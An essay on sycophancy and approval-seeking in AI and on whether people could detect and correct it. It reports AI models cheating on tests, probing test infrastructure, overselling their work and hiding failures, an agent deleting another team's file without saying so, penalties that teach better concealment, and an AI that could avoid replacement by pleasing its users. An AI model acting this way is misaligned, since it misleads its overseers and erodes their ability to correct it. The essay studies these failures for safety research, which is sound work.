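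That is what one would expect if people give low ratings for errors they discover and high ratings for errors they miss. But the researchers' method of identifying harm exaggerates the contrast. They often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and regretful users give low ratings. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The fact that most of these users kept their false beliefs is stronger evidence, although some may have changed their minds later and not come back to say so.

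Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs-up ratings, and the study suggests that some of their other tools do better. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, an automatic rater like the reward model in RLHF, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited harmful replies. The answers it picked were harmful about as often as answers picked without it, so it didn't favor harmful replies as the users did, but it did little to reduce them.

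### Why misbehavior should be visible at first

People notice a good deal of chatbots' flattery. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Anat Perry, a social psychologist not involved in Cheng and colleagues' study, said that people notice more of the flattery the longer they use a chatbot, and that it makes them feel good. Developers notice it too, and Anthropic reports that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

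In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen gives a reason to expect early warnings. Unlike a schemer, an AI that wants a high score on its current task can't wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, and it has little reason to care whether anyone finds out next month. For example, an AI adviser rated every Friday might invent a figure to improve its rating, even if the police will contradict it on Monday.

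Such an AI should therefore leave evidence. Developers might see it find a new way to cheat in each new setting, which would suggest that it was looking for ways to cheat. They might also see it make a blatant, desperate attempt to rescue a task that was going badly. Honest tests might reveal its motives too. There is already some evidence for this part of the argument, since current models write the expected answers into their programs and play down problems in their work.

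The warnings would be weaker if developers kept revising old scores, because that would lengthen the AI's time horizon. An AI that seeks influence would also have a reason to hide misconduct, perhaps including misconduct by other copies of itself.

Mallen is more doubtful about how people would respond to the evidence. The misbehavior might never look serious enough to make developers stop, so much of the danger comes when they already suspect that their AIs are misaligned. They might also mistake a schemer for a reward-seeker. In the city, everyone might know that the adviser sometimes rounds its figures in its own favor, and keep using it because the streets are still lit and patrolled.

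People can also know that an AI cuts corners without knowing which of its work is bad. Mallen compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Researchers can run an experiment to see whether a change makes an AI more capable, but safety research involves more questions that no quick test can settle. An AI that tries only where someone might check would therefore do sounder work on capabilities than on safety, and its developers might enter a dangerous period with plans that only looked good.

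Poor work on hard-to-check questions doesn't prove that an AI has this motive. It might be trying its best but lack the skill, because its training gave it so little feedback on such questions. An AI that wants a high score might improve quickly if developers described a better standard and it believed they would apply it, whereas an AI that lacked the skill would have to learn it.

### Help from other AIs

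People can get help checking an AI's work. Researchers have tried using AI to split a task into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticize an answer, or argue against another AI in front of a human judge. One study of debate states its result in its title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Its judges couldn't read the whole story being debated, much like a resident who can't see the police records. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges had several sources of information for testing an argument. The reward model in the flawed reading experiment had only the argument.

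If that carries over to harder questions, persuasive AI needn't make people worse judges, as long as someone equally persuasive argues the other side. But Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that most work on AI assistance hadn't tested it on subtle errors that mislead people. Help with catching ordinary mistakes may not be enough against a system whose training has removed the mistakes people usually catch.

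The adviser can also learn to optimize for an AI assistant's verdicts if they are used in its training. When Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to filter the training data, the remaining manipulation was sometimes of a kind the judge didn't recognize. It is probably safer to have the assistant report its findings to people and to keep them out of the adviser's training, though the city then gives up an easy way to improve the adviser.

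The auditor might want approval too, but that could give it a reason to report the adviser, as with the AI guards discussed earlier. The city would still have to tell whether the auditor's report was true, and Mallen expects this sort of control to become unreliable for the most capable AIs.

### Noticing a change in society

All this evidence concerns single answers or single conversations. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged one piece of work at a time. Cheng and colleagues' participants read one reply or had one chat, and nobody checked on their relationships a year later. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately and couldn't follow a person across conversations. The slow failure Christiano describes would require whole institutions to lose track of what was happening, and none of these studies measured whether institutions would notice.

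An event can expose a bad answer, as when a traveler arrives at the airport without a ticket. There may be no such event when the change is gradual. Suppose residents' belief that the city is safe moves one percentage point further from the truth each year. Two surveys of 1,000 people can easily differ by four points by chance, so the drift would take four or five years to stand out. Even then, the surveys would show only that opinion had changed. To learn that it had become less accurate, the city would need crime figures that didn't come from the adviser.

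Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty even with the best data available, half a million conversations. Among the conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. But the researchers couldn't identify the cause. The models might have changed, users might have grown more willing to confide in them, or different people might have started leaving ratings.

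Sharma and colleagues also suggest how small effects might add up. Someone who acts on a false belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it, and then make further decisions from there. At work, teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. That could shift an industry's priorities before AI had replaced anyone. The researchers offer both as possibilities and can't test either with their data.

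Cheng and colleagues' method gives some reason for optimism. Participants couldn't see what flattery had done to them, because each met only one kind of model, but the researchers found the effect by comparing two groups. A society doesn't need every resident to notice a change, as long as someone makes such comparisons and other people believe the findings.

Such comparisons will get harder as more people take advice from similar systems. They need people whom the AI hasn't influenced, and researchers who can collect and interpret the results without relying on the systems they are studying. A city could keep a few districts without an AI adviser for comparison, but it would have to set them aside before it had any sign of trouble.

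## Third crux: whether people could still correct course

After people notice a fault, they still have to fix it. If residents discover that the city's adviser has been falsifying burglary figures, they can try penalizing, retraining or replacing it. Christiano's hopeful argument assumed that at least one of these would work.

### What a penalty teaches

When developers penalize a sycophant, it may become a saint or, as Cotra warned, learn to hide its misconduct better. If it hid its misconduct well enough, people might be unable to tell which had happened. In one of her examples, a model earns approval for developing vaccines quickly, so it secretly releases pathogens it already understands. If investigators traced a release to the model and developers penalized it, the model might stop releasing pathogens, or it might switch to ones that couldn't be traced.

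In the formula that Shapira and colleagues analyzed, training multiplies each kind of answer's share by exp(β · r). This shows how the second outcome could arise. Suppose 70% of the adviser's reports are honest, 25% contain clumsy falsifications and 5% contain careful ones. Honest reports earn 0.5, and falsified ones earn 0.9 if residents believe them. Residents then learn to spot the clumsy falsifications and give them −1.

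With β at 5, the clumsy falsifications almost vanish, but the careful ones grow from 5% of reports to about 35%. Residents who count only the falsifications they can spot would think they had solved the problem, even though the total share of falsified reports rose from 30% to 35%. A harsher penalty for the clumsy ones would change almost nothing. But if residents could also catch half of the careful ones, that share would drop below 1%. So the outcome depends much more on what people can detect when they apply the penalty than on how severe the penalty is.

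Evidence from current models is mixed. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) found that stern warnings cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%, but that some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, so it is only a rough analogy. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes similar tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and most of the models tested did not admit to cheating when asked.

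Researchers already disagree about which branch of Cotra's fork they are seeing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did so because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested.

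### When trial and error stops working

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people would probably survive any AI problem they could see and keep trying to fix. The dangerous problems are therefore the ones that people never see or that are too large to leave a second chance. Wentworth thought that training on human feedback made unseen problems more likely, because it rewards an AI for hiding a problem from its raters as well as for not having one.

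Optimists, as Cotra describes them, expect plenty of chances to practice, because they think milder versions of the problem will appear in weaker models and the solutions will carry over to stronger ones without much trouble. Pessimists expect very little practice on the hardest part, deliberate deception. Many of them think only a couple of years will separate the first real schemers from AIs powerful enough to determine humanity's long-term future.

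Practice at fixing small failures can also backfire. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries that a good solution might be expensive, and that people might not agree to pay for it until they had seen a clear warning. A society that was good at fixing small failures might never have the medium-sized one that would serve as that warning. If the city corrected every false burglary figure within a week, the council would have little reason to pay for dispatchers and analysts who could replace the adviser.

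### Research that only looks good

Developers expect AI to do much of the research that would make later AI safe. If that AI produces what Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, calls Potemkin work, people lose their main tool for correcting the fault.

The size of the problem depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. Suppose that at human speed, a much stronger AI and a reliable way to control it are both five years away. If AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold and safety research only twofold, the stronger AI arrives in six months and the way to control it in two and a half years. Mallen thinks this kind of gap could persist even after AI had fully automated capabilities research. Even developers who knew that the safety work was unreliable might already have let AI make the important decisions.

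AI that was bad at research could help if people planned to slow AI development and do the safety research themselves, because it would give them more time. Mallen isn't sure this would be a net benefit, because the same sloppiness could also damage public understanding. The skills needed for hard-to-check research may also be the ones that set off very rapid progress in AI, in which case AI would become useful for safety only when little time was left.

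The most direct remedy is better grading of safety work, especially near the end of training. A few carefully graded examples might be enough to improve the work of an AI that wants high scores, though they wouldn't give it better motives. Such an AI may also respond to a description of the grading if it believes the description, so Mallen recommends that developers keep a part of the AI's instructions in which they never lie about rewards. Developers couldn't exploit that trust for long, because an AI that learns from its work would probably discover the lie and stop believing them.

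Making the AI's score secure, as in Redwood's satiation proposal, might also free it to do honest work. These remedies are all much easier to apply to an AI that wants a score than to a schemer, which could produce excellent research on every topic except those that threatened its plans.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a case of approval training going wrong, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of it. The update combined a new reward based on users' ratings with other changes, such as better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

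OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. A small number of users tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers had a vague impression that something was off, but the company gave more weight to favorable numbers like those from the trial and released the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

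User approval misled OpenAI twice, first when users' ratings helped train the model and again when users' reactions helped persuade the company to release it. The testers' doubts came from a different kind of evidence, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to weigh such doubts against a good score.

OpenAI corrected the model quickly once it was in wide use, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, even before it began to restore the old version. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some models early, and to block a release over bad behavior even when the measurements looked good.

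Another of OpenAI's planned repairs is less clearly an improvement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon regret, as delayed ratings did in the shopping experiment, but it would do less about flattery that people never regret. It would also reward the model for how people feel much later, like the repairs in Christiano's story.

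OpenAI was able to reverse course quickly because it controlled which version ran, the fault was obvious to many people, and the model did nothing to prevent its own removal. All three conditions might be missing with an adviser that the city had relied on for ten years.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Ordinary users got no transition period, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By August 12 all subscribers could select it again, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

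Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and about 13% described relying on it for work. One student said GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Posts about losing the choice of model were more likely to include demands for users' rights, which Lai considers an important reason private complaints became a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how many ChatGPT users agreed.

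OpenAI then tried to limit GPT-4o's influence without removing the model. In late September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The company had already presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, so it was restricting GPT-4o in exactly the conversations that mattered most to that model's defenders. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts, records this and later disputes.

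On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though users without a subscription couldn't choose it. Its defenders protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. This time OpenAI didn't give in, and it removed the model on February 13. The earlier protests had kept GPT-4o available for about six months.

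These users were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and people can like a warm manner without liking flattery. But warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a flattering model more and are more inclined to use it again. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem.

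GPT-4o did not have to plan this. Clarke feared that dependence on AI, or opposition from AI systems, would block a correction, but in this case the opposition came from people. A capable approval-seeking AI that did want to avoid replacement would have an obvious strategy, which is to please the people who would decide whether to keep it.

OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. That may be a sensible compromise, but it also means that a trait people like can outlast the model that had it, even when the developer is trying to move away from it.

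The episode gives the hopeful side limited support, because a company was able to withdraw a popular model over users' objections. But the users who objected were a small minority, and OpenAI had a newer product to offer the rest. If most of the city's residents loved their adviser, an elected council would have a much harder time removing it, and a company with rivals might lose disappointed customers to them.

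### How well correction works now

Poor work on a difficult project can be much harder to recognize than flattery, which is fairly easy to spot once people look for it. In a 2026 essay, an AI safety researcher who had run Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, demanding tasks wrote that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. On some very hard tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time and didn't make this clear in its reports.

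The researcher tried to correct this by having a second copy of the model review the first one's work. That helped, but the reviewer sometimes concluded from a write-up that a failed project had succeeded, occasionally even when it had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. The runs that cheated often looked best. Measures designed for one project removed roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

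The essay attributed the behavior mostly to habits that training had rewarded on hard-to-grade tasks, and didn't claim that the models had a secret plan. An AI company employee replied that this picture was accurate but left out how much had gone right: current models don't appear to seek power or subvert their training, and they generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. (The British tests found less candor, though they covered different models and tasks.) The essay's author gave about a 70% chance that these faults would shrink greatly within a year on comparable work, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. The author expected them to persist on questions where even experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

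More recent figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce the cheating that testers know how to detect. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

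A nearly eightyfold difference between models is strong evidence that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training capable AI. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly. However, the rates include only cheating that the test could recognize. A model that took the better branch of Cotra's fork would have a low rate, but so would one that cheated only in ways the graders missed. Even a low rate can mean many incidents, since an agent that cheated on 0.8% of a million similar tasks would cheat 8,000 times.

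Good behavior on such tasks also doesn't establish that a model would be safe if it could do serious damage. METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

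If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it may not stay low as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. People can still correct today's models by retraining them, restricting them or switching them off. That gives them a chance to make the next models trustworthy, but Potemkin work is a reason to worry about how well they will use it.

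### Whether a halfway state can last

Christiano's slow failure requires a society that has partly lost control to stay that way for some time. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, he estimated that a robot takeover would come perhaps a year after things went wrong, which left little time for that, though the estimate depended on how early alignment failed. If people had enclosed the sun in solar collectors by 2050, he wrote, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He described the slow part at length because he thought it included people's last chances to avoid disaster.

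Shulman answered that such a society would soon either repair the damage with the help of fairly well-aligned AI or lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which each country still ended up at one extreme or the other. For example, the United States and China might be taken over by their own AI systems, while Japan solved alignment in time and kept its AI systems and robot army under human control.

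Shah was more optimistic about where most societies would end up. He somewhat expected people to solve the slow problem by default, because AI could strengthen human reasoning. A truthful AI adviser would make residents better at judging the next adviser, but one that told them what they wanted to hear would make them worse at it.

A toy model shows when each view would be right. Let E be the number of uncorrected faults in the city's institutions, and suppose that people fix

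0.2 × E × (1 − E/200)

of them each year. The first part means that people would fix a fifth of the faults if they could see clearly. The part in brackets is the share of their information that is still reliable, which falls to nothing at 200 faults. People can therefore fix at most 10 faults a year, which they do when E is 100. Beyond that point there is more to fix, but people are worse at finding it.

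If AI adds 8 new faults a year, the number of faults in the city settles at about 55. Contrary to Shulman's expectation, this halfway state lasts, and it is fairly graceful. But if a shock pushed the number above about 145, repairs would fall behind and never catch up. If AI adds more than 10 faults a year, there is no stable level. The table shows what happens to a city that starts with 55 faults.

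| New faults each year | Result | Time until people can fix nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stays at about 55 faults | Never |
| 11 | Loses control | About 70 years |
| 20 | Loses control | About 12 years |
| 50 | Loses control | About 3 years |

Failure stays slow for decades only when faults appear slightly faster than people can fix them. That would be a strange coincidence, especially if AI were also changing quickly. Much faster failures look more like the takeover that Christiano expected to follow. Shah's point corresponds to a higher rate of repair. If AI made people twice as good at fixing faults, a city with 11 new faults a year would settle at about 33. The same AI might also add faults, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

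The model leaves out the AI's own reaction. An approval-seeker that understood its position might wait, like Cotra's Alex, until people could no longer punish it, which would make the last stage more abrupt. Christiano describes military leaders who give an order and find that the automated system ignores it. They would probably panic and try to respond, but they would have to rely on the same kind of system to do so.

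In the model, whether a reform works depends on when people make it. When a city has 100 faults and gets 11 new ones a year, the total grows by only about one a year, so residents have little reason to feel urgency. If they cut new faults to 9 a year at that point, the total would fall back to about 68, but the same cut would come too late if they waited until the total reached 140.
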